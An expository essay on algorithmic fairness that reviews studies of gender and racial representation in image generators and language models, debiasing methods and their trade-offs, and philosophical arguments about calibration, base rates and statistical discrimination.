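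One of the losing methods removed gender from the embeddings mathematically, which pushes admission rates towards demographic parity. It admitted a weaker class, probably because it ignored real differences between male and female applicants. A rubric can preserve such differences if they appear in the listed qualifications.

The method can't protect against prejudice that works through the qualifications in its rubric. In another test, the researchers added a bonus for applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric included field of study, so the model learned the bonus and the quality of the admitted class fell. The method also needs a rubric that contains nearly everything relevant. The employer's files list only the certificate, so using a rubric would help the employer no more than leaving out group membership.

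### What the researchers knew beforehand

Each of these tests depended on information that the training labels did not contain.

| Test | Source of the cleaner labels | True gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legast and colleagues | Course results before the researchers damaged them | Close to zero, and chosen for that reason |
| Lenders; Defrance and colleagues | Exam results | 3.5 points in the pass rate |
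| Sariola and colleagues | Fictitious applicants made equal by design | Zero |
| Parikh and colleagues | Radiologists' outlines | Not assumed; 0.040 in the model's performance |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions scores before the researchers damaged them | Not assumed; whatever the scores contained |

The groups in the first three rows were equal or nearly equal, so these tests, like Brown and Dai's, provide very little evidence about World 1. Such data favour methods that push groups towards equality, yet some of those methods still failed.

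Developers can't repeat the tests in which researchers deliberately distorted the labels, because nobody has the employer's files from before the managers' prejudice affected them. They can instead pay experts to relabel a few hundred cases, wait for an outcome such as an exam result, or run an experiment on the people who assign the labels. The experiment is the only option that doesn't require measuring who is actually good at the job, so it can't reveal each group's base rate.

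## Correcting image generators and language models

When a model predicts whether a student will pass an exam, researchers can check the corrected prediction against the student's result. They have no such result to check against when someone asks an image generator to "draw a CEO", because the request describes no particular person. The picture still has to show someone of a particular sex, age and race, so anyone who calls the generator's choices distorted must first say what the right choices would have been.

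### Three standards for one request

Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, find three standards in earlier research, where the choice among them is rarely defended. If a generator draws ten CEOs, the standards require the following.

- *Current statistics*: the pictures match the real proportions. Women run about 10% of Fortune 500 companies, so one of the ten is a woman.
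- *Equal shares*: five of the ten are women, whatever the statistics are.
- *Deliberate over-representation*: most or all of the ten are women, to compensate for past exclusion or draw attention to it.

A generator that draws three women shows too many by current statistics and too few by either of the other standards. Even a perfect record of every CEO in the country would not settle how many it should draw, because the user hasn't specified whether the picture should show the world as it is. The employer had a different problem, which was that its records were consistent with more than one possible truth.

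Even current statistics, which may look like the neutral option, depend on someone's choice of country, year and job definition. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, uses US labour statistics in which women are 46% of cleaners but only 29% of janitors, and a picture of a person with a mop could show either job. A company may still have to consider current statistics because of US rules on "truthful outputs".

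Most people also ask for only one picture. To match a figure of 10%, the generator would have to pick at random and draw a woman one time in ten. If it always draws the most likely person, every CEO it draws will be a man. The employer's yes-or-no hiring rule exaggerated a gap in the same way.

### What users prefer

Richter and colleagues tested which standard ordinary people favour, using a sample of 719 Americans representative in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated 15 statistics, including the share of men among CEOs, firefighters, nurses, "kindergartners" (presumably the teachers), thieves and terrorists. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images of ten people from one of these categories, with between zero and ten women, and chose the most appropriate image.

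On average, people chose images with proportions close to those they believed were real. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the difference was not statistically significant. For CEOs, nurses and terrorists, people preferred proportions a little nearer to an even split. For example, they believed that 80% of CEOs were men and preferred images in which about 66% were. Women and men gave similar answers, as did people with high and low scores on a scale of sexist attitudes.

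The individual answers are more mixed than the averages. Only 26% of participants chose exactly the proportion they had estimated. This probably understates the preference for realism, since many others were off by one person out of ten and may have forgotten their estimate. 14% wanted only the typical sex, such as ten male firefighters. Just 5% chose equal shares, and 12% put the rarer sex in the majority.

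CEOs, the usual example in this debate, fit the main finding least well. Only 18% of the people asked about CEOs wanted the share of women to match their own estimate of the actual share. About 64% wanted a higher share, though most of these still wanted women to be a minority.

A preference like this doesn't settle what a company ought to do. People other than the viewers also have a stake in the pictures, and a preference for all-male firefighters doesn't show that such pictures are harmless to women. The preference also follows what people believe the proportions are, and those beliefs can be wrong. Participants put the share of women among CEOs at 20%, twice the figure for the Fortune 500. If people learn such proportions partly from pictures, a generator that matches their beliefs may be matching beliefs it helped to create. Richter and colleagues raise this possibility, and they also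 think that people might change their minds after considering the principles involved. They accept that a designer may put an ideal ahead of users' wishes, but ask that the designer do so openly.

### How far the output departs from reality

A developer who adopts current statistics as the standard can at least measure the error. *Newer Is Not Fairer* measured it for four generations of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, using 100 images for each occupation and model. On average, the share of women in the images was below the real share by 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 28 in version 2.1, 31 in the XL version and 20 in version 3 Medium. Women make up 48% of scientists in the US figures, but only 1 to 18% of those in the images. The models also drew too few female cleaners, even compared with the lower figure for janitors.

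The four models draw too few women in almost every job, and the shortfall is even larger, 26 to 46 points, in jobs that people associate with women. "Exaggerated stereotypes", as people often describe such errors, is therefore only partly right, because a generator that exaggerated the real pattern would draw too many women in those jobs.

*The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorted occupations by their share of women in Finland, counted the women in images from two commercial generators, and found the same skew in one of them.

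| Women's real share of the occupation | Women in Ideogram's images | Women in DALL-E 3's images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 90% | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| 60–90% | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| 40–60% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| 10–40% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Under 10% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram's figures all fall within the real ranges, so image generators can avoid the error. A correction that fixed the other product's figures would distort Ideogram's.

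Language models can exaggerate real group differences in the text they write. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) had language models invent workers in 41 occupations and compared them with US statistics. The models produced too few women in jobs held mostly by men and too many in jobs held mostly by women, so a graph of the output against the real share is S-shaped. One possible cause is a setting called temperature, which developers can lower to make a model choose its likelier options more often. If lowering it squares the odds, a 70% chance of writing about a woman becomes 84%, a 30% chance becomes 16%, and an even chance stays even. Midjourney's pictures show a similar all-or-nothing pattern. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. In nearly all of those 11, women hold more than 47% of the jobs, which is their share of US employment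 overall.

Other language models over-represent women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. For every model, men made up less than 20% of the characters in the median occupation, compared with a real share of about 47%. By contrast, *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a gap of no more than about two points between men and women before any correction, though gaps between ethnic groups exceeded 10 points. Developers may already have trained some of these models to write about women more often, but the output alone can't confirm that. Either way, the assumption that AI under-represents women is too simple a basis for a correction.

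### Newer image systems

Many recent image generators pass the user's request through a language model, which interprets it and adds detail. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four generators of this kind with four that lack a language model. They used 1,024 prompts, ranging from an occupation alone to a long description, and made ten images for each.

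The generators with a language model followed the prompts more closely, but the people in their images were less varied. The images also became less varied as the prompts grew more detailed. Specifying one trait in a prompt tended to reduce variation in the others too. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair.

Part of the cause seems to be the system prompt, a hidden instruction from the developer on how the language model should treat the request. Removing it weakened the association with gender in the model's internal representation of the text. When Park and colleagues converted that representation back into words, the traits in those words matched the finished image 64% of the time. Removing the prompt gives better evidence than comparing the two families of generator, which differ in many ways besides the language model.

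The study's score measures distance from equal shares, so it doesn't show that the newer systems exaggerate real proportions. Women are 87% of registered nurses in the United States, and a generator that matched this figure would count as heavily biased. The study does show a loss of variety, which matters under any of the standards if all botanists or actors begin to look alike.

Some failures are errors whichever standard one adopts. Qwen-Image, one of the newer systems, drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", which might be defensible. But when Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked it for "a woman mover helping with relocation" in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, it still drew a man in every image they sampled.

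They wrote three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes. One left a trait open, one specified the stereotypical trait and one specified its opposite. In scenes where all three images from the open prompt showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. When asked for the opposite, it still drew the stereotype in 31% of images. Stable Diffusion 3 had the same weakness.

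Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype in about a third of the 4,705 candidate scenes, and Dai and colleagues kept only those, so the benchmark can't measure how common such leanings are. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 had many of the same defaults when the prompt didn't specify the trait, but the detailed tests of explicit requests covered only Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.

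### Telling a generator to be diverse

The easiest correction is to add words to the user's request. Google's Gemini is the best-known example of this going wrong. In February 2024, users found that it drew black Vikings and Asian Nazis when nobody had asked for them, and Google suspended the image service, as Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) recount in *FACT-OR-FAIR*. Showing a more diverse range of people is at least defensible when the request is for "a CEO", but Gemini also did it for requests about history, where it led to factual errors.

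Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this loss of factual accuracy in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. Each of the 756 cases in their benchmark, DoFaiR, pairs a group of people in a historical event with the races or sexes that were actually present. A language model extracted the facts from Wikipedia, and two people who checked a sample of 130 cases judged about 93% of the labels correct.

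The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of these groups. They used either no diversity instruction or one of two: a request for people "from diverse gender / racial groups", or an added statement that anyone could hold the role regardless of gender or race. Software sorted the faces into seven racial categories. In the table, accuracy is the share of those categories that a picture correctly included or left out, and the ranges cover the two instructions.

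| What DALL-E 3 received | Accuracy on race | Surplus racial groups per picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 65% | 1.3 |
| Request with a diversity instruction | 56–57% | 2.0–2.2 |
| The same, with facts recalled by a language model | 61–66% | 1.5–1.8 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69% | 1.0 |

The instruction made the pictures less accurate, but adding facts from Wikipedia made DALL-E 3's pictures more accurate than they had been with the plain request. Facts that a language model recalled helped less reliably.

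Some of the surplus groups are probably mistakes by FairFace, the face-sorting software. Huang and colleagues checked it against human judgement on 100 generated images and found that it got race wrong about 20% of the time. Such errors would inflate the surplus in every row, so the changes between rows are more trustworthy than the size of the surplus in any single row.

Wan and colleagues summarise the effect as a 181.66% rise in divergence from the true level of diversity and an 11.03% fall in factual accuracy. The first figure can make the effect seem larger than it is, because it averages DALL-E 3's relative changes and most of it comes from gender, where divergence rose from a low base of 5 points to about 21. Their results also give identical figures for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion on all four measures for one of the gender instructions, which looks like a copying error.

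Looking up facts works for the signing of the Declaration of Independence because a particular group of people was in the room. It helps much less with "a CEO", because a developer could look up the share of women among CEOs but would still have to decide whether to use it.

For open requests like this, an instruction can at least preserve what the user specified. Park and colleagues' method, FairPro, uses the generator's language model to predict which stereotypes a request might trigger and write a new system prompt to counter them. If the user asks for a male art teacher, the teacher stays male and the other traits vary. The method reduced the skew at every level of detail and lowered Qwen-Image's score on a standard test of prompt-following only from 0.877 to 0.874. That test covers features such as the number, colour and position of objects, so it wouldn't detect historical inaccuracies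 such as a black Viking.

Identifying the right stereotype is the hard part. When Dai and colleagues gave their correction methods the exact stereotype a scene evoked, the best ones raised a combined score for low bias and faithful pictures by up to 9.5 points. The gain was at most 2.9 points when the methods had to find the stereotype in a database.

### Scoring facts and fairness separately

*FACT-OR-FAIR* separately tests whether a generator gets facts right and whether it treats people fairly, which many tests conflate. It uses two kinds of question about each of 19 US statistics on topics such as employment, crime and life expectancy.

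An objective question asks which sex or race has the highest or lowest rate, and the answer comes from official figures. A subjective question describes a situation, such as a security guard wondering which of four people is least likely to have been shoplifting. It gives only each person's name, age, gender and race. To score well on these questions, a model has to choose each group about equally often over many runs.

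Huang and colleagues prove that a model can't do well on both measures if both apply to the same answers. Suppose there are *k* groups and a share *a* of the answers name the correct one. The answers are most evenly spread if the rest divide equally among the other *k* − 1 groups, so evenness, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be at most

−[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*.

With two groups and 90% accuracy, evenness can be at most 0.47. It can reach 1 only when the model is right no more often than chance. This conflict between truth and fairness disappears when accuracy and evenness are measured on different questions.

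GPT-4o, the best of six language models on average, scored 96% on factual questions about gender and 55% on those about race. On subjective questions, it scored at least 96% for fairness on both topics. DALL-E 3 was the best of the four image generators, but its factual scores were only 58% for gender and 30% for race, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. These low scores may be due more to the questions than to the generator, since it's hard to know what a portrait of "the highest" crime rate should look like.

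The fairness score also has a weakness. It combines evenness with how closely a model's spread of answers matches between "highest" and "lowest" questions, and a model gets full marks if it does perfectly on either measure. An image generator that drew only white men would therefore get a perfect fairness score. On the factual questions, Midjourney scored only 64 out of 100 for gender evenness, but its overall fairness score was high because it drew much the same mix of people whatever the question.

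Accurate statistics pushed GPT-4o towards judging individuals by their group. When the prompt for a subjective question stated which group had the highest rate, the model chose a person from that group 66% of the time for gender and 50% for race, compared with 50% and 25% by chance. Supplying facts to DALL-E 3, by contrast, improved its pictures of history.

### When groups should be treated differently

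Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, distinguish more carefully among three kinds of fairness test. *Descriptive* questions are about the world as it is, such as which religion has more followers in a country. *Normative* questions depend on a value, which the test's designers should state. *Correlation* tests, such as "The woman worked as…" or "draw a CEO", leave open whether the output should match reality or an ideal.

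In a review of 37 earlier benchmarks, 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike, and more than half were correlation tests. A model could do very well on most of them by ignoring group membership. But sometimes the right answer depends on the group. For example, US law has applied the compulsory draft to men but not women, and a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates.

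Wang and colleagues therefore built eight sets of 2,000 questions each. The four descriptive sets cover religion, occupations, law and asylum, and the four normative sets cover harmful assumptions, offensive statements, affirmative action at work and cultural appropriation. Answering correctly requires distinguishing between groups in half of each set and treating them the same in the other half.

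They use two scores. *Difference awareness* is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the right group. *Contextual awareness* is the number of those correct picks divided by the total of correct picks and cases in which the model singled out a group when it shouldn't have. If a model picks the right group 600 times and wrongly singles one out 200 times, its difference awareness is 60% and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 75%. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero on difference awareness.

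The researchers tested ten models in late 2024:

- Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8B and 70B)
- Mistral 7B and Mistral NeMo 12B
- Gemma 2 in two sizes (9B and 27B)
- GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o were almost perfect on two popular older benchmarks but seldom scored above 75% on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

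The researchers then tried four debiasing prompts on three of the larger models. One read, "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." The prompts lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. The drop was larger on normative questions, but it also occurred on factual ones. A model could correctly answer that women were over-represented in an occupation, then deny it after being told to be fair. This is the clearest case in language models of a correction that removes a real difference along with a false one. In a less formal trial, Gemini was told to avoid stereotypes and suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the part of China's last emperor.

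Prompts that stressed equity instead made the models distinguish between groups more often, including where they shouldn't, so contextual awareness generally fell as difference awareness rose. A general instruction seems able to change how often a model distinguishes between groups, but not to improve its ability to tell when it should.

The normative sets need some care because their "right" answers are value judgements. One set counts it as correct that employers should try to recruit more black management analysts. Someone who opposes affirmative action would get a low score without misunderstanding anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against averaging the eight scores.

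For correlation tasks, they recommend letting the user choose. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so Google Translate has offered both English versions of sentences such as "o bir doktor" (he or she is a doctor). An image generator could likewise show several CEOs or ask which kind the user wants.

### Results from 2026

The models in that study are now old, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, ran the normative half of the benchmark on ten newer ones, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. Earlier studies had mostly taken low scores to mean that models don't recognise relevant differences between groups.

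Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that models can recognise these differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They tested a two-step prompt in which the model first decides whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then answers the question. This prompt gave higher difference awareness than four alternatives in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, even though one alternative included worked examples from the test itself. In at least 38 of the 40, it beat an instruction to review the first answer and remove any bias.

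The result supports their explanation, though a prompt that makes a model consider different treatment might raise this score by making the model draw more distinctions of every kind. Even when Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct answer to the first step, the final decision sometimes didn't improve or became worse.

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, give a reason to distrust small differences in any of these scores. They put questions from the same benchmark to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied only the layout, using 11 ways of presenting the options and asking for the answer either before or after the reasoning. For a typical model and question set, layout accounted for 90% of the variation in difference awareness across repeated runs, and the rest was chance. The variation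 was large enough to move some models from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

### Removing stereotypes from inside a model

Researchers can look for the parts of a network that produce a stereotype and switch them off, instead of adding instructions. This works well only if those parts do nothing else useful.

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested this in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, with two kinds of sentence. In "The sister is nice, isn't…", "she" follows from the meaning of "sister", which they call factual gender. In "The nurse is nice, isn't…", "she" follows only from a stereotype, which they call stereotypical gender.

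They began with circuits, sets of connected parts that together reproduce most of a model's behaviour on a task. The circuits for guessing gender from a stereotype and for telling gender from a pronoun overlapped heavily. In Llama, the stereotype circuit alone reproduced the model's full performance on the pronoun task.

They then found the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers and set their output to zero. The table gives Llama's average probability for the expected word.

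| Neurons switched off | Stereotyped answer | Correct answer from word meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 90.1% |
| 50 | 47.0% | 79.9% |

Switching off 50 neurons cut stereotyped answers by about 21 points and correct ones by about 12. Stereotyped answers fell more, so the overlap is only partial, but the loss of accuracy is serious for a model that people use to write English. Llama had chosen the right word in every factual sentence before the change, and afterward it got about one in ten wrong. A developer who tested only for stereotypes would have missed these errors.

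*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025), an earlier study, had more encouraging results. The researchers studied Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into many separate features. These features can be more specific than single neurons, which often serve several purposes. The researchers switched off features that affected the model's answers, then checked whether the model still matched names to a gender or race and still assigned professions to particular groups.

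The best choice of gender features reduced bias in the professions by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. The best choice of race features reduced bias by 34.2% but lowered accuracy by 2.1%. Other ways of choosing features did much worse. One reduced accuracy on the race of names by 14.5% with little benefit, and another could raise racial bias by more than 95%.

Shan and Mueller's reduction in gender bias had fewer side effects than Veloso and Schütze's but was also much smaller. Shan and Mueller measure bias by Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares. If a model assigned a profession to women 90% of the time, a 6.1% reduction in that divergence would lower the share to about 89%. Switching off ten neurons in Llama also did little harm, while the larger intervention caused serious damage. The two studies used different models, different parts and different checks, so they don't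 contradict each other. Together they suggest that a developer can safely remove a little gender stereotyping and that the risk grows with the amount removed.

There is also some evidence that models use partly separate neurons for treating groups equally and for distinguishing between them. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the neurons most associated with distinguishing between groups, difference awareness fell by 17% on average. Switching off those associated with equal treatment reduced correct equal-treatment answers by 35%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had far less effect. But the researchers selected the neurons separately for each question, already knowing its right answer, which a developer correcting a live product couldn't do.

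That "sister" means a woman is part of the language, whereas the fact that 87% of nurses are women describes a population and could change. "Factual gender" in *GKnow* covers only knowledge of the language, and the check on names in Gemma doesn't cover knowledge of populations either. A model could pass both tests and still have lost accurate knowledge of how many women and men do each job. It might even seem improved by Shan and Mueller's measure, because answers closer to equal shares count as less biased regardless of the real shares.

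Their third task is closer to a test of knowledge about a population. They asked the model which level of education goes with each profession and compared its answers with US labour statistics. Switching off the kind of features that had worked best for gender and race moved the answers 75.5% further from the real figures, and the model began to give every teacher a bachelor's degree. Switching off features chosen by their correlation with education levels moved the answers 30.7% closer. So the same technique can make a model's answers about real differences less accurate or more accurate, depending on which features the developer switches off. A developer could find out which has happened by asking the model descriptive questions, such as Wang and colleagues' set on occupations, before and after the change.

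## When acting on an accurate base rate is unfair

Suppose independent experts have reassessed the employer's workers and confirmed that it is in World 1, where the base rate of good work really is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. An applicant from B could accept this and still object to being judged by it. She might argue that knowing her group doesn't improve the employer's prediction once it has read her application, or that the employer has no right to use her group even if it does. Evidence can settle whether a statistic is true and whether it improves a prediction about a particular person, but not whether it is right to use it.

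### What group membership adds to other facts

In World 1, 80% of A's certificate holders are good workers, compared with 40% of B's, so an applicant's group still helps predict whether she is a good worker after the employer has seen her certificate. But the same base rates, 40% and 20%, would also arise if 500 people in A and 250 in B held certificates and 80% of the holders in both groups were good workers. In that case, group membership would have no predictive value among certificate holders. An employer that marked down a certificate holder for belonging to B would be making a mistake, because it would be counting B's shortage of certificates against someone who has one.

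Evidence is often less clear-cut than this. Suppose the employer at first knows only an applicant's group, then runs a job trial that 90% of good workers and 10% of poor workers pass. By Bayes' rule, passing multiplies the odds that the applicant is a good worker by nine in either group, and failing divides them by nine.

| What the employer knows | Chance of good work, A | Chance of good work, B |
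| --- | --- | --- |
| Group only | 40% | 20% |
| Passed one trial | 86% | 69% |
| Passed two independent trials | 98% | 95% |
| Passed one trial and failed another | 40% | 20% |

Strong evidence about the individual almost removes the difference, but the difference returns when the evidence is mixed. Group statistics therefore matter most when the employer knows little about the applicant, and the employer can often find out more.

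### One person, many groups

The applicant from B also has an age, a sex and a home town, and each of these has a base rate too. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives the example of Emily, a white woman aged 20, to whom an algorithm has given a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in

- 80% of white people,
- 80% of 20-year-olds,
- 67.5% of women,
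- 70% of white women aged 20.

The scores in this example are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, so we can't say what Emily's score of 8 means without choosing a group for her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibrating the scores for more groups helps, but it can't remove the problem unless prediction is perfect, because for any algorithm that makes mistakes, we can define a group of only the people it got wrong.

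Using the narrowest group, which puts Emily's risk at 70%, is often sensible. But narrow groups contain few people, so their rates are uncertain, and someone still has to decide which traits to count. The problem of choosing a group affects every prediction, including one based on a certificate, so it is not a special argument against using race or sex. It does mean that the 20% figure describes group B rather than the applicant. An employer that judges her by that figure has picked one of her many groups and should have a reason for picking it.

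### Hedden's coins

Philosophers have tried to work out which statistical measures, if any, fairness requires. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines people who each receive a weighted coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads for anyone whose label is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

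Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as marked, the results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin lands heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
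| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm fails 10 of the 11 measures Hedden checks, all but calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal. He argues that fairness can't require a measure that a perfectly fair algorithm can fail. He accepts that failing one of the 10 may still be evidence of unfairness, and he says only that calibration *might* be a requirement.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a coin's label describes that coin alone, since the coin can be tossed any number of times. A court can't release the same defendant over and over, so it relies on the records of similar people. They think people have some right to be treated as individuals, which using other people's records may violate. Predictions made this way might therefore be fair only under extra conditions about who bears the harm of mistakes, and equalized odds could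 be one.

This exposes a gap in Hedden's argument, but equal error rates are an odd remedy, because they don't make anyone's treatment more individual. Hedden also has a version without coins, in which borrowers are randomly assigned to the two rooms and any well-calibrated algorithm can be used to predict loan defaults. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm hasn't wronged anyone for being in room B. Hedden acknowledges a more serious limitation, which is that a room is not much like a race. Nobody has suffered historical oppression for being in room B, and the room has no influence on how a coin lands. His example shows that fairness doesn't require meeting these measures for every way of grouping people, but it leaves open how much a failure matters when the groups are races.

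If fairness requires calibration, it may sometimes also require using group membership, which is an awkward consequence. In another of Hedden's examples, the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. The only way to give calibrated scores is to judge people by their room, and Hedden is inclined to accept that fairness may sometimes require this. The employer in World 1 is in a similar position, because a model that ignores group gives all certificate holders a score of 60%, which is wrong for both groups.

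Other philosophers doubt that calibration is a general requirement of fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and sees little reason to treat algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that violating calibration is unfair only in some cases.

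### Eva's base rate tracking

In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed a different requirement, *base rate tracking*, under which the difference between two groups' average scores should equal the difference between their base rates. Eva defends it in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024), arguing that any difference in treatment needs a matching difference in the relevant behaviour, and that a real difference in behaviour should affect treatment.

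In World 1, scores of 80% for A's certificate holders and 40% for B's average 40% across group A and 20% across group B, so they pass. A model that ignores group averages 30% in both groups, so it fails. In World 2 the results are reversed. The model that ignores group passes even though its scores are too low for both groups, because the measure covers only gaps. The measure also requires the true base rates, and an employer in World 2 that took them from its own files would pass the wrong model.

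Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration. Calibrated scores always satisfy it, because their average in each group equals the group's base rate. Yet this weaker requirement is still incompatible with equalized odds, except in trivial cases. *Reevaluating COMPAS* reports that COMPAS departs significantly from base rate tracking. This is possible because COMPAS satisfies only a weak form of calibration, in which a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group but the score need not equal that risk.

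Eva's case against requiring calibration rests on an example about drivers, which Hu reproduces. The example has four equally common types of driver, and an algorithm scores drivers by credit rating alone.

| Driver | True risk of an accident | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

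The scores are not calibrated within age groups, because a score of 5% corresponds to a lower risk for old drivers than for young ones. But both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and an average risk of 3.75%, so the algorithm satisfies base rate tracking. Eva considers it fair to both groups, since the errors cancel out.

Hu disagrees, because old drivers with good credit are the safest of all but receive the same score as riskier young drivers. It is little consolation to them that other old drivers are scored more leniently than their risk warrants. The algorithm also separates young drivers by credit rating, which has nothing to do with their risk. Both complaints seem fair to me coming from individual drivers, and pointing to the average for a whole age group doesn't answer them.

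### Being judged by other people's records

In 1995 the black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. If most of the black men in the building were staff, an accurate base rate supported her guess. Hedden cites the case in connection with *moral encroachment*, a view on which such a belief may be morally objectionable even if nobody acts on it.

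This is wrong partly because the woman could easily have found out more before deciding who he was. That supports a principle of not relying on group statistics when better evidence is easy to get. A ban on judging anyone by other people's records would go much further and would also rule out the certificate, which predicts good work only through the performance of earlier holders. Viganò and colleagues therefore hold that other considerations can outweigh the right to be judged as an individual.

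Ignoring an accurate statistic can also harm people. Eva gives the example of a court whose algorithm predicts similar reoffending rates for men and women, even though women reoffend much less. Suppose the rates are 20% for women and 40% for men, with equal numbers of each, and the court detains anyone whose risk is above 25%. If the court knows nothing else and ignores sex, it will estimate everyone's risk at 30% and detain all the women, 80% of whom would not have reoffended. The people harmed can belong to a disadvantaged group, as when leaving the race term out of the old kidney equation made its estimates less accurate for black patients.

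But the doctor uses the statistic to benefit the patient, while the employer would use it to turn people away for the firm's benefit. In World 1, hiring certificate holders only from A reduces the errors from 400 to 300, but it denies jobs to all 200 of B's good workers because of how other people in B perform.

The employer may have a third option, which is to give every certificate holder the job trial and hire those who pass. It would then turn away 40 good workers and hire 10 poor ones in A, and turn away 20 good workers and hire 30 poor ones in B. That makes 100 errors, far fewer than under either rule, and the employer doesn't use group membership at all. The trial costs money, and some decisions allow no such test, but an employer that could afford one has a weak excuse for relying on the base rate.

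### Differences that injustice produced

B's lower base rate might be the result of worse schools. The employer didn't run the schools, and its prediction is just as accurate whatever caused the lower rate. But if the employer acts on the prediction, people who already had a worse education will also be turned down for jobs.

Hedden would separate the prediction from the response to it. He compares the problem to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city would do better to keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes than to scrap the charge. Similarly, an employer could keep accurate scores and set a lower cutoff for B, or the government could improve the schools. Hedden concedes that such measures may be politically impossible, and that changing the algorithm may then be the best option.

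*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) describes a labour market in which employers help create the difference they observe, whereas the reasoning above assumes they have no effect on it. The paper models *statistical discrimination*, in which employers use group membership as evidence about something they can't see directly.

In their model, the two groups start out identical. Workers decide whether to pay for training, and only trained workers can do the better job. Employers see each worker's group and the result of a test, which is a pass, a fail or unclear. Suppose that

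- the better job is worth $8,000 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly between zero and $10,000;
- half of trained workers pass the test, and the other half get an unclear result;
- 90% of untrained workers fail, and 10% get an unclear result;
- putting an untrained worker in the job costs an employer five times what it gains from a trained one, so it wants to be at least 83% sure.

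If employers expect most workers in group A to be trained but not most in group B, they will give workers in A, but not B, the benefit of the doubt when a result is unclear.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of the job without training | 10% | 0% |
| Expected gain from training | $7,200 | $4,000 |
| Share who train | 72% | 40% |
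| Chance that a worker with an unclear result is trained | 93% | 77% |

The last row justifies the employers' policy, since 93% is above the 83% they need and 77% is below it. Their belief about B is accurate because they act on it. If all of them gave B the benefit of the doubt, 72% of B would train, and their new belief about B would be just as accurate. One employer can't bring this about alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

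An accurate figure for B therefore doesn't show that the difference is natural or permanent. It would still be wrong to "correct" the 40% in the employers' records to 72%. The 72% describes what B's workers would do if employers treated them differently, and an employer that relied on it today would put untrained people in the job.

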